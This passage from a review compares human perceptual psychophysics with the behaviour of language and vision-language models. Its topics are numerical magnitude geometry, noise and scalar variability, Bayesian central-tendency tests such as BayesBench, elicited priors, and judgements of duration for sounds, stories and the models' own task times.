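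This experiment tested a single direction, which Cacioli had estimated from 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the late layers could use magnitude in a way that the experiment missed. The work of Zhu and colleagues suggests another explanation. When Mistral solved their addition problems, changing the hidden states of the numerals affected its answer mainly before layer 14. After about layer 20, only changes at the last token of the prompt had much effect. By then, the model had apparently extracted the necessary information from the numerals and moved the calculation elsewhere, so the logarithmic pattern that remained at the numeral may have little effect on the answer.

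### What counts as noise in a model

*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, April 2026), a follow-up, used the same hidden states to look for scalar variability. Cacioli measured how much the hidden state for each number varied across the five carrier sentences, then fitted a power law to this spread as a function of the number's size. Cacioli took an exponent of 1 to mean scalar variability and 0 to mean constant spread. Along the direction that tracks magnitude, the average exponent was −0.19 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, −0.21 for Mistral and −0.09 for the version of Llama without instruction training. Spread fell as numbers grew, which Cacioli describes as the opposite of the human pattern.

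An exponent of −0.19 means that spread falls by about 35% for each tenfold increase in the number. In the full hidden state, the exponents were only −0.03 to −0.05, and they shrank to between −0.005 and −0.009 after Cacioli removed the average effect of each sentence. The direction was consistent, but the size of the fall depended heavily on the measure.

The target of 1 is also a problem, because it is right for an evenly spaced scale and these models have a logarithmic one. Constant noise on a logarithmic scale already amounts to scalar variability. If the spread around 10 is equivalent to 1 unit, scalar variability would make it 10 units around 100 and 100 units around 1,000. An exponent of −0.19 on a logarithmic scale would make it about 6.5 and 42 units. The spread still grows with the number, but more slowly than the number, so the coefficient of variation falls. On this reading, the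 models depart from scalar variability without reversing it.

Spread across sentences differs from a person's trial-to-trial noise. The invented listener heard the same 2.0-second tone five times and gave different answers, whereas a model given the same sentence five times computes practically the same hidden state each time. Cacioli's spread comes from changing the words around the number, like playing the tone in five different rooms, so it measures the effect of context. A number's spread correlated with its frequency in web text at about 0.84, perhaps because common numbers appear in more varied contexts. Cacioli acknowledges that the measure is only a proxy for noise. Five sentences also give a poor estimate of spread, typically off by about a third, and Cacioli used the same five for every number, layer and model, so the agreement between layers is less impressive than it looks.

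Sampling temperature adds real trial-to-trial variation, but the experimenter decides how much. A temperature of T raises the model's original odds of one answer over another to the power 1/T. If the original odds of answering "larger" are 3 to 1, the model gives that answer 75% of the time at a temperature of 1, 90% at 0.5 and 63% at 2. Suppose these odds grow smoothly with the ratio of the two numbers and the Weber fraction is 0.20 at a temperature of 1. The Weber fraction would then be 0.10 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 2, so an experimenter could place this model anywhere in the human range by changing the temperature alone.

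Cacioli recorded only each model's most probable answer, the one it would give at a temperature of 0. The Weber fractions in the table therefore reflect differences between pairs with the same ratio, some of which a model judges correctly and others wrongly, and not variation between repeated trials. Psychologists usually assume that a person shown the same pair repeatedly would sometimes give one answer and sometimes the other.

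The spread of a model's numerical estimates of one stimulus would be a closer match to the human measure. Researchers could sample the model many times at a stated temperature, or calculate the spread from its probabilities for every possible answer. Either method would give a coefficient of variation at each magnitude. But the randomness would still be in the choice of tokens rather than in an estimate of quantity. A model that writes its answer one digit at a time could turn 352 into 452 as easily as into 353, and people's estimates don't scatter that way.

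Agreement between average ratings can't show whether models share human compression or noise. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave GPT models written descriptions of tones and asked how similar the tones were. GPT-4's ratings for pitch correlated with people's at 0.92, almost as high as the 0.95 correlation between two halves of the human group. But the researchers averaged ten ratings per pair before comparing them, which removes most of the noise.

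### Dots, squares and circles

Pictures of objects prevent a model from reading the answer off the digits, as it can with written numbers. *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open vision-language models, which accept both images and text, on 10,800 computer-made pictures of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies, human figures or plain dots. The models, which dated from 2021 to 2025, chose the number of objects from a list. Four of them, including Qwen3VL-8B, were right 71–84% of the time, while the other three scored 16–27%.

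The four better models averaged 95% correct for 1 to 4 objects, 86% for 5 to 20 and 52% for 20 to 100. Their near-perfect scores up to four resemble people's, but above that the pattern differs from human estimation. Neighbouring numbers in the test mostly differed by a factor of about 1.6, so a person with a coefficient of variation of 0.15, estimating without counting, would choose correctly about 88% of the time, whether there were 18 objects or 46. The models' average error also rose from 4% of the true number to 17%, whereas scalar variability would keep it roughly constant. However, the study had no human participants, and people with unlimited time would count.

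Each of the seven models underestimated, on average, when a picture had more than 50 objects. The list of answer options may have caused some of this. Chance performance was 8.3%, which suggests that the models chose among the 12 numbers used in the test, the largest of which was 100. If so, any wrong answer for a picture of 100 objects had to be an underestimate. The researchers also asked for free answers but didn't score them because some replies ran out of space before reaching a number.

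The researchers also used the images to check the link between geometry and performance. They gave the language part of each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n up to 100 and examined how it spaced the numbers. In the four better models, a logarithm accounted for 93–95% of the variation along the main direction, compared with 70–76% for a straight line. But a logarithm also accounted for 84% in InternVL3-1B, the least accurate model. Logarithmic spacing is evidently not enough to make a model good at judging how many objects it sees.

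In *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) gave people and five models the same task. Each picture contained 100 shapes, a mix of black squares and white circles. The 240 participants, 40 in each of six languages, chose the approximate percentage of squares from ranges such as 21–30% and picked "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares. The models did the task 40 times in each language.

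People judged the percentages accurately. The two models trained to reason before answering, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, came close to them, but GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 reported too few squares when there were more than 50. For each additional square, these three models' reports rose by 0.44 percentage points less than people's, while the reasoning models' reports rose by 0.11 points less. This difference in bias doesn't show whether the models' answers were noisier.

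The reasoning models estimated percentages well but did not use words like "most" and "many" the way people did. People most often chose "most" when they had judged that 91–100% of the shapes were squares, while the reasoning models most often chose it at 51–70%. The middle half of people's uses of "many" covered 40–80%, compared with 30–50% for the reasoning models. The models' narrower range is partly expected, because 40 runs of one model vary less than 40 people do, and the researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever they could.

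## Does a model's pull toward the middle of the range mean what it means in people?

On the learning view, people's estimates shift toward the middle of the range because their measurements are noisy and they have learned roughly what to expect. Some AI models show the same bias, but it could have a different cause. A model's noise may be unlike a person's, and there can be almost no noise when the prompt gives the stimulus in text.

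Most of the direct evidence comes from BayesBench, a set of tests that Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) introduced in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*. *BayesBench*, a later benchmark by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), shares the name but tests how models update their beliefs over a conversation.

### The experiment

Ma and colleagues gave nine models four tasks. In the marker task, the model estimates where a mark lies on a line from 0 to 1. In the line task, it estimates the ratio of a shorter line to a longer one. In the maze task, it estimates the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. In the duration task, it reads part of a meeting transcript and estimates how long the conversation lasted. The duration task used only text. The other three came as text, as an image or as both, and the text versions of the marker and line tasks were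 drawings made of typed characters.

Each task had three sessions with overlapping ranges, like those in Jazayeri and Shadlen's timing experiment. The models have no memory between calls, so each prompt included earlier stimuli and the model's answers to them. The researchers set the temperature to 0.7 and asked for a number without reasoning. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-5 Mini, so they used the lowest reasoning setting.

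They then fitted three kinds of observer to the answers. For a stimulus x, the linear observer answers

w · x + b,

where w and b can take any value. The static Bayesian observer gives the familiar weighted average, w · x + (1 − w) · μ, with a fixed prior mean μ. The sequential observer moves its previous estimate a fraction of the way toward the new stimulus, and further when it is less sure of that estimate. Once the fraction settles down, this is the iterative observer from the human timing experiments.

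The static Bayesian observer can't fit the answers better than the linear one. If w is 0.8 and μ is 0.5, its answers follow a line with a slope of 0.8 that starts at 0.1, and the linear observer can produce the same line with b at 0.1. Any advantage for the Bayesian family must therefore come from its other versions, mainly the sequential one, which accounts for the influence of earlier trials. Ma and colleagues accept that a good fit in one condition proves little, so they also measured how the fitted weights changed when they altered the task.

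### Scoring the direction of change

In a Bayesian observer, the weight on the prior (1 − w) should rise when measurements become noisier or the prior becomes more precise. BayesBench includes five manipulations meant to have one of these effects. Two add text to the prompt, two blur the image, and one extends the trial history to 20 trials. A manipulation scores +1 if the fitted weight on the prior rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls. It scores 0 if the weight ends up above 0.9, because the model's estimates then barely depend on the stimulus.

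An imaginary model answers 0.66 on average when the marker is at 0.7, and 0.34 when it is at 0.3. The slope is 0.8, so the weight on the prior is 0.20.

| Condition | Weight on the prior | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | | |
| Prompt warns of noise and asks for Bayesian behaviour | 0.17 | −0.03 | −1 |
| Prompt gives the range of recent values | 0.26 | +0.06 | +1 |
| Constant blur | 0.40 | +0.20 | +1 |
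| Increasing blur | 0.31 | +0.11 | +1 |
| 20 earlier trials in the prompt | 0.20 | 0 | +1 |

The model's consistency score for this task is +3. (In the real analysis, the blurred conditions have their own normal value, taken from trials with images alone.)

Only the direction of the change counts, because the right size depends on how well the model perceives the stimulus. For example, if the prior has a standard deviation of 0.2 and blurring doubles an ideal observer's noise from 0.02 to 0.04, its weight on the prior should rise from 0.01 to 0.04. If blurring doubles the noise from 0.1 to 0.2, the weight should rise from 0.20 to 0.50. The second change is about ten times as large as the first, though both responses are ideal.

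This rule makes the score fairly easy to earn. If the five changes went up or down at random, a model would score 3 or more almost one time in five. A very accurate model also has an advantage, because its weight on the prior is already close to 0 and can hardly fall, and an unchanged weight counts as a success. One of the prompts also contains the instruction to "behave like a Bayesian observer", so a model could gain that point by following it.

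### What the models did

All nine models had positive total scores across the three tasks that used images.

| Model | Line ratio | Marker position | Maze distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
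| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Random changes would give totals with a standard deviation of at most about 3.9, so only GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick are individually clearly above chance. More accurate models generally had higher scores, though Phi 4 and Gemma 3 scored reasonably well despite low accuracy. Qwen2.5 VL had a perfect score for markers and a negative one for line ratios, so the score doesn't seem to measure a general trait of the model.

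The evidence for Bayesian observers was stronger with images than with text. This fits the idea that noise causes the bias, since typed characters give a marker's position almost exactly. But the difference could also arise because a model guesses more often when it can't read a picture.

Ma and colleagues also tested how the models combined text and images. The best weighted average of two independent, unbiased estimates weights each in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. In the maze task, GPT-5 Mini's error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images, where 1 is the error from always answering the middle of the range. The image should therefore get a weight of about 0.25%. Giving it 10% would raise the error to 0.022, more than double the error with text alone. GPT-5 Mini had the highest consistency score, but it combined the two sources poorly because it gave the image too much weight.

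When given both the text and the picture, Llama-4 Maverick was more accurate than the best weighted average of its answers to each alone. A flexible statistical model also predicted its combined answers better than a weighted average did. Llama may use the text to help interpret the picture, rather than form two separate estimates and then mix them. Ma and colleagues suggest that it combines information more efficiently than people do, but they base this on earlier experiments in which people combined sight and touch.

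The text and image in BayesBench describe the same stimulus, so an answer near the true value doesn't show which one the model used. Xie and Alanwar (2026) made the text and image conflict in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* If the text puts a marker at 0.3 and the image puts it at 0.5, an answer of 0.4 suggests averaging and an answer of 0.3 suggests copying the text. Six vision-language models gave more weight to more reliable sources, but their weights changed only 11–82% as much as an ideal observer's, and many of their answers copied the text.

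### The human comparison

Ma and colleagues collected human answers through a website that people could use on a phone or computer, and they tested people on only two of the manipulations, constant blur and the longer history. They found that GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were about as accurate as people or better, but they don't report how many people took part, so it is hard to judge how reliable the human figure is. They present the human data only as a reference point and rely on earlier psychophysics for the claim that people behave like Bayesian observers.

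The paper prints a graph of typical human responses, adapted from Thurley, next to Llama-4 Maverick's answers. Thurley's graph of the pull toward the middle shows simulated responses from the noisy-integrator model, so a system with no explicit prior can produce even the curve used to represent human behaviour.

### Other ways to get the same slope

Suppose a model reads the marker correctly on 60% of trials and answers 0.5 on the rest. Its average answer for a marker at 0.2 is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. A Bayesian observer with a weight of 0.4 on a prior mean of 0.5 has the same average. Blurring the image makes the model guess more often, which flattens the line and scores +1. The cut-off at 0.9 excludes only a model that guesses on more than nine trials in ten. The guessing would be visible in the individual answers, because the Bayesian observer's answers cluster around 0.32, while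 this model always answers 0.2 or 0.5.

In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to judge the slant of surfaces covered in dots. The models mostly chose from a few values, such as 0° and 45°, whatever the true slant. Often a single value made up more than half of a model's answers, and including four worked examples in the prompt did not help. People underestimate slant, reporting about 56% of the true angle for regular dot patterns, but their answers change smoothly with the true slant. The models' image encoders contained information about the slant, so much of it was probably lost when the models turned it into a number. After extensive training on the task, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave 171 different answers instead of three, and its average error fell from 48° to 5°.

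Copying from earlier answers also flattens the line. If a model's answer is 0.8 times the current marker plus 0.2 times its previous answer, the slope of its answers against the markers is 0.8 when the markers come in random order. The settled sequential observer follows the same equation, so a good fit to that observer shows that earlier trials affect the answers but doesn't show why.

A model's earlier answers can influence later ones even when there is no noisy stimulus. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) gave 22 open models a yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and supplied the answer as if the model had given it. Changing only that answer changed how the models replied to a different question about the same subject, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had GPT-5 Nano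 and Kimi K2.5 rate how winning or losing various sums would feel. The power-law exponent was about 0.16–0.20 when each rating had its own prompt and 0.34–0.56 when the context included the model's earlier ratings. Including those ratings made the new ones less compressed, so earlier answers can also change how a model uses a response scale.

A model could also produce the bias by following a range stated in the prompt. When Ma and colleagues gave the models a false range, the models' errors increased. A model that merely keeps its answers within the stated range would make such errors, and so would a Bayesian observer who believed the prompt.

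A lack of bias is equally hard to interpret, because a noiseless Bayesian observer gives the same answers as any other perfectly accurate system. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is one reason they measure changes instead of relying on the slope.

### Manipulations that separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions if the researchers change the range or the trial history. The predictions below are for simple versions of each.

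| Manipulation | Learned range | Fixed guess | Copying earlier answers | In BayesBench? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the range | Bias follows the range | Bias stays centred on the guess | Bias follows the range | Yes |
| Widen the range around the same middle | Bias weakens | No change | No change | No |
| Remove the trial history | Bias no longer follows the session | No change | Bias disappears | No; the shortest history was 3 trials |
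| Keep earlier stimuli but change the answers shown with them | Little change | No change | Answers follow the changed ones | No |

BayesBench can therefore rule out a guess that stays the same in every session, but it can't easily separate learning the range from copying earlier answers. The most useful addition would be to rewrite the model's earlier answers, which an experimenter can't do with a person's. Ma and colleagues did try reversing the order of the stimuli, which shows whether order matters but doesn't separate learning from copying. It would also help to both state a range and blur the image, because a Bayesian observer should rely more on the stated range when the image is blurred, while a model that simply follows the prompt should rely on it equally whether or not the image is blurred.

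Researchers who train their own models can test the role of noise directly. *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness* (2026) varied the noise in a vision model's training. The model's pull toward earlier stimuli was absent without noise and strongest at the highest noise level. This is good evidence that noise can cause a sequential effect in a neural network, though commercial language models learn very differently.

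*Variable names provide priors* (2026) tests the prior and the evidence separately. It gave five language models prediction tasks with meaningful variable names, then up to 20 examples that contradicted what the names suggested. A Bayesian observer whose prior came from the names closely matched how four models' predictions changed, but matched DeepSeek-V3.2's less well. For those four, the names had no detectable effect on how strongly each example counted, as the theory requires if names change only the prior. Qwen3.5-397B had a prior of 0.72, or odds of about 2.6 to 1, and each contradicting example shifted the odds by a factor of 1.22, so about five examples would cancel the prior (1.22⁵ is 2.7). The tasks don't involve perceiving a magnitude, but the method is stricter than checking whether a slope becomes flatter.

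Other results fit Bayesian observers less well. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gave language models long series of numbers whose distribution changed partway through. The models' predictions did not adapt the way an ideal observer's would if that observer assumed a constant distribution. An observer that expected change might fit the models better, as the drifting-mean observer did for people.

The same curve may also be weaker evidence in a model than in a person because researchers have less background knowledge to interpret it with. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that the value of behavioural evidence relative to evidence about internal workings depends on such knowledge. Psychologists have compared people who differ in timing noise and changed the order of trials for the same person, but there is little comparable evidence for most of the models in BayesBench.

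### Recovering a model's prior

Some earlier work tried to measure models' priors by iterated learning, in which each answer helps to generate the next question. Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to predict the lifespan of a man of a given age. If it answered 65, the next question was about a man whose age was a random number from 1 to 65. They ran 100 of these chains of questions for 12 rounds each.

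With h for the predicted lifespan and d for the age in the question, each round draws

d from p(d | h), then a new h from p(h | d).

If the model's answers are random draws from its posterior, the influence of the chain's starting point gradually fades, and the answers come to follow the prior p(h). The method therefore assumes that the model behaves like a Bayesian, so a plausible result isn't independent proof that it does.

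The peaks of GPT-4's distributions matched those of people for lifespans, film takings, the length of poems, pharaohs' reigns, film running times and cake baking times. GPT-4's answers often varied less than people's, and they were more realistic for pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate. The researchers compared the distributions by eye because the human results were available only as graphs.

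For coin flips, the chains ended up close to 0% or 100% heads, as they do for people. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model with no such prior could produce this result. Suppose a model always predicts the proportion it just saw, so that after 3 heads in 10 flips it predicts 30 in 100. The next rounds of 10 simulated flips might give 4 heads, then 6, then 5. Once a round gives 0 or 10 heads, the chain stays there. On average the proportion doesn't change from round to round, so 70% of chains that start with 3 heads eventually end at 0 and 30% at 10. Of those that start with 5 heads, more than half would reach 0 or 10 within 12 rounds.

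Cui and Yu therefore changed the starting value, which should not affect the final distribution if the chain reflects a prior. GPT-4o mini's results depended on the starting value almost exactly as this calculation predicts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers centred on 50% heads wherever the chain started. For lifespans, all six models they tested reached similar distributions from different starting ages, so the lifespan priors are more believable than the coin-flip ones.

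A related result concerns how much models vary when they judge the same probability repeatedly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models about future events, five times each at a temperature of 1. As in people, judgements near 0.5 varied most and those near 0 or 1 varied least. Their Bayesian explanation supposes that the judge imagines N cases and combines the result with a prior centred on 0.5, whose strength is β. If the underlying probability is θ, then

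mean = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β) and variance = Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)².

With N at 10 and β at 1, the average judgement for an event with a probability of 0.9 is 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.08. For a probability of 0.5, the average is unbiased and the standard deviation is 0.13. The judgements therefore show a central tendency bias and, like people's, vary more in the middle of the range than near the end.

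However, almost any judge's answers would vary less near the ends of the scale, because answers that average 0.99 can't go above 1. Zhu and Griffiths also report that the models' answers don't distinguish the Bayesian explanation from one in which random noise distorts the imagined cases. The models broke the rules of probability much as people do, but a judge who always answered 0.5 would show similar errors.

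*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven newer models on a different rule, the law of total probability, and found that the most and least consistent models differed about 4.5-fold. The models' persistent errors were specific to certain questions, which a uniform pull toward 0.5 would not easily explain.

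## What a model's judgement of duration measures

The invented listener judged the length of a tone that had just ended. Researchers sometimes use "time perception" in AI models to mean this ability, but they also use it for three others: saying how long an event in a story would feel, estimating how long the model's own work takes, and rating how far apart two dates seem. A model could be good at one of these and poor at the rest.

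| What the model judges | A typical question | What the model has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| A sound | Which of these two clips is longer? | Audio tokens, whose number grows with the duration |
| An event in a story | Which evening felt longer to the character? | A description, and what people have written about time |
| Its own work | How many seconds will this task take you? | The task, its own text and sometimes a clock |
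| Dates | How similar are 1874 and 1890? | Two numerals, and what texts contain about those years |

Bias, noise and the Weber fraction mean roughly what they mean for people only when the model judges the sound, because only the sound gives it an interval to measure. The model's own work also has a true duration, but the model doesn't automatically receive it.

### Presented sounds

In clock theory, a person times a tone by counting pulses from an irregular pacemaker. An audio encoder, by contrast, always turns a tone of a given length into the same number of tokens, so the model needs only to compare the lengths of two token sequences. If it gets the answer wrong, the error probably arises after encoding, when the model processes the tokens.

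Sun and colleagues found signs of this. Their human listeners did better at comparing two clips than at judging one clip against a cut-off of 2.4 seconds, probably because they had to remember the cut-off. The best models showed no such advantage. Kimi-Audio, for instance, scored 64% on comparisons and 75% on the cut-off. With only a hundred questions of each kind, that gap could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the human gap.

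To find out where the information was lost, they took the audio encoders out of eight systems and trained a small classifier on each encoder's output to answer the same questions. The classifiers typically scored above 60% on duration, while most of the complete systems scored close to 50%. Each classifier was trained on only 50 questions and tested on 50, so a single score of 60% could be luck, but the agreement across encoders is more convincing. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, which did at least as well overall as the classifiers trained on their encoders.

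Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. In one example, MiMo-Audio was asked whether a clip was longer than 2.4 seconds. Its written reasoning described listening to the sound and timing it at about 2.5 seconds, and it wrongly concluded that the clip was longer. A model can evidently write a plausible account of a measurement without having measured accurately.

### Melodies at different speeds

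The experiment that Abbood and colleagues adapted measures something less direct, the range of note lengths at which people recognise a tune. In 1991, Richard Warren and colleagues played people familiar tunes in which every note had the same length. Half the listeners began with notes of 40 milliseconds, which became longer until they recognised the tune. The others began with notes of 3.6 seconds, which became shorter. A seven-note tune lasts about 0.3 seconds with the shortest notes and 25 seconds with the longest. The median listener recognised tunes when the notes lasted between 160 and 1,280 milliseconds.

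This experiment measures the range of time over which people join sounds into a pattern. People can't make out notes that are too short, and they stop hearing a tune when the notes are too long, even though each one is audible. Nobody in the experiment estimates a duration, so it can't provide a Weber fraction.

A transformer, the type of network behind most of these models, can attend to a whole recording at once, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to share the human upper limit. Abbood and colleagues tested the seven of their 21 models that had passed the screening when given labelled recordings. They used 14 note durations and gave the models eight labelled tunes with notes of 320 milliseconds. Chance accuracy was 12.5%. The models' average accuracy peaked at about 50%, at a note duration inside the human window. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the others and still scored around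 80% when the notes were very long.

The match with people is less impressive than it looks, because seven of the 14 durations lie within the human window and a peak placed at random would fall there half the time. The researchers had also chosen examples from inside the window. When they changed the speed of the examples, using notes of 113 to 640 milliseconds, the peak moved with the speed. With the fastest examples, the models got almost nothing right. Abbood and colleagues conclude that the window is a property of the listener in people but depends largely on the prompt in current models. This is a reasonable reading of the model results, but the people had also practised at 320 milliseconds, and a fully matched experiment would vary their practice speed too.

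The lower limit may have an equally ordinary explanation. All the models did poorly on notes shorter than 160 milliseconds, and the researchers point out that software often divides audio into chunks of about that length. At 40 milliseconds per note, four notes would fall in one chunk.

Some of the errors came from a bias towards a famous title. When notes were longer than 1,280 milliseconds, models often answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" to other tunes. The median rate of these false answers was between 36% and 60%, depending on the speed of the examples, compared with 3–5% for a typical other title. Replacing the titles with codes such as "D4" reduced this bias and raised the average peak above 60%. A researcher who saw only the original curve might have wrongly attributed these errors to the models' sense of time.

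Writing out the pitches of each example also helped, but most models still did worse as the notes grew longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed nearly perfect even at 3.6 seconds per note. Musicians can recognise very slow tunes by transcribing them as they listen. Gemini may do something similar, though its answers alone can't show whether it does.

### How long an event in a story would feel

In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) tested five illusions of duration using only text. In one pair of passages, Emily spends an evening at home, doing a series of chores in one passage and lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan in the other. Bao and Srikumar told people and models that both evenings lasted equally long and asked which felt longer to her. Across pairs of this kind, people chose the empty period 70% of the time and models chose it 84% of the time.

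The other four illusions concern emotional events, an odd item in a repetitive series, unfamiliar tasks, and events in a wrong or disrupted order. Earlier research suggests that each of these makes time seem longer. The illusion in Emily's case depends on the timescale. A few seconds filled with sounds or flashes seem longer than a few empty seconds, but a busy evening seems shorter than an empty one. The researchers therefore asked both which event in each pair felt longer to the character and which felt longer to the reader while reading.

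Sixty people answered 25 questions each, drawn from 250 hand-edited pairs. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3 70B, judged the same pairs. The pairs covered five illusions, each from two points of view, for a total of ten conditions. People showed the predicted preference in seven conditions, and the models leaned the same way in all seven. Across all ten, the models chose the predicted option an average of 17 percentage points more often than people did, with a 95% interval of 12 to 21.

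A stronger preference need not mean a stronger illusion. If 70% of people would find the empty evening longer, a model that gives the most likely human answer will choose it every time. Bao and Srikumar suggest this as one explanation for the difference between models and people, alongside noise in the human answers. The settings may have added to the difference, because the researchers made nine of the 14 models choose the most probable token at every step, which can turn a 70% preference into a 100% one.

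Predicting an illusion is also different from undergoing it. In a laboratory, an experimenter might play a continuous tone and a silent gap of the same length, and the listener judges the tone to be longer. The listener misjudges an interval that really took place, and doesn't need to have heard of the illusion to do so. Emily's evening never took place, and the instructions already state that the two versions were equally long. The question therefore tests only knowledge of how boredom feels, which people have from experience and a model can get from text, just as someone who has never been seasick can say which of two crossings would be worse.

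The people in this study were also imagining the evening, so their answers may reflect beliefs about time as well as any distortion of it, as the researchers acknowledge. The comparison is therefore mostly between human beliefs and a model's version of them. The reader's question comes closer to testing a real interval, because people need a few seconds to read each passage. When asked it, people showed no reliable preference for the busy evening, as experiments with short intervals would predict. Models chose the busy evening 59% of the time on the same pairs and 76% of the time on a larger set. The study collected few human answers per pair, so it may have missed a small preference. But models could show their preference without feeling any duration, because they can infer the expected answer from knowing that busy passages take more effort to read.

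Bao and Srikumar ran two checks that help to explain the models' choices. In the first, they removed words that named or evaluated the difference between the passages, such as "unfamiliar". Most preferences remained, but the preference for Emily's empty evening fell toward chance, so the models had relied heavily on wording there. Removing those words may also have made the evening sound less empty. In the second, they read the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, which referred to psychological research or a named theory in 39% of cases, although the prompt mentioned neither. The model chose the predicted option about 81% of the time with such references and 82% without them, so recalling the literature probably does not explain the strength of the effect.

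A better test of whether a model undergoes an illusion would use sound. Researchers could play filled and empty intervals of various lengths to a model that accepts audio and find the lengths at which it judges them equal. If the filled interval had to be shorter to seem equal, the model would be making the same error people make, about a stimulus it had actually received.

### How long the model's own work takes

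Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as summarising a document or fixing a program, and then timed how long they took.

| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

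The ratio and the correlation measure different failures. If GPT-5 overestimated every task by a factor of six, dividing its answers by six would make them perfect. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in actual times unexplained, so large errors would remain after that correction. The correlations for the two smaller models were not statistically different from zero. Their median ratios are closer to 1 only because their guesses happened to be about the right size.

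The large overestimates seem to come from knowledge of how long people take. GPT-5 predicted tens of seconds or minutes for work it finished in a few seconds. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, the median overestimate fell from 7.8 times to 3.8 times. This happened because longer reasoning slowed the work, which brought the actual times closer to human ones, not because the model had become better at timing itself. Qwen3-8B, which tended to underestimate, did so by even more when it reasoned first, because its estimates did not allow for the extra text.

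GPT-5 also seemed to judge duration by difficulty. In 11 pairs of tasks chosen because the one labelled harder finished sooner, it identified the slower task only twice. Someone guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time. But the evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because some of the differences were tiny, such as 8.3 seconds against 8.4, and the other three models scored about 50%.

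The models' estimates were unreliable even for tasks they had done themselves. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. In longer tasks involving software tools, GPT-4o reported 30 seconds for runs of about ten minutes. People also make mistakes when unexpectedly asked how long something took, but they have lived through the interval and remember some of what happened. A model has only the text in its context, which does not normally show when it produced each word.

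Feedback helped to some extent. After learning that it had overestimated the duration of one task by a factor of about four, GPT-5 overestimated five new tasks by a factor of 2.3 on average, compared with 13.2 for five earlier ones. However, some of the improvement may have come from the change of tasks.

### What a token count or a clock would change

The time a model needs to write a reply is roughly

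T = n · v,

where n is the number of tokens and v is the number of seconds per token. A model could in principle keep track of n, since its own text is in its context. It has no direct access to v, which depends on the hardware, the network and how many other people are using the service. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home computer, so v would be 0.02 in one case and 0.10 in the other. A token count is therefore enough to rank two replies produced at the same speed, but not to time either of them in seconds.

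In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking by showing six open models 300 pairs of chatbot replies that differed greatly in length and asking which reply had taken longer to generate. In the versions without timestamps, they told the models that the same system had written both replies at a constant speed. The table gives the percentage correct for three of the models.

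| Information in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.3-70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 67 | 91 | 92 |
| Text and token counts | 93 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Text and timestamps | 81 | 94 | 99 |
| Timestamps that contradict the text length | 27 | 74 | 99 |
| Contradictory timestamps and token counts | 13 | 40 | 99 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models can perceive the passage of time. But at a constant speed the longer reply always takes longer, so the question is about the length of the text. BayesBench's transcript task has a similar weakness, because longer conversations usually contain more words. When the timestamps contradicted the length, Qwen2.5-7B mostly relied on length and was wrong, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, used the timestamps. QwQ's success is useful, but it requires only subtracting the start time from the end time.

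The same study found that most models wrote shorter answers when a user claimed to be in a hurry. On average, answers were about 11% shorter for easy science questions and 6% shorter for very difficult ones. Models might do this because they understand that fewer words take less time, or because people who ask for a quick answer usually want a brief one.

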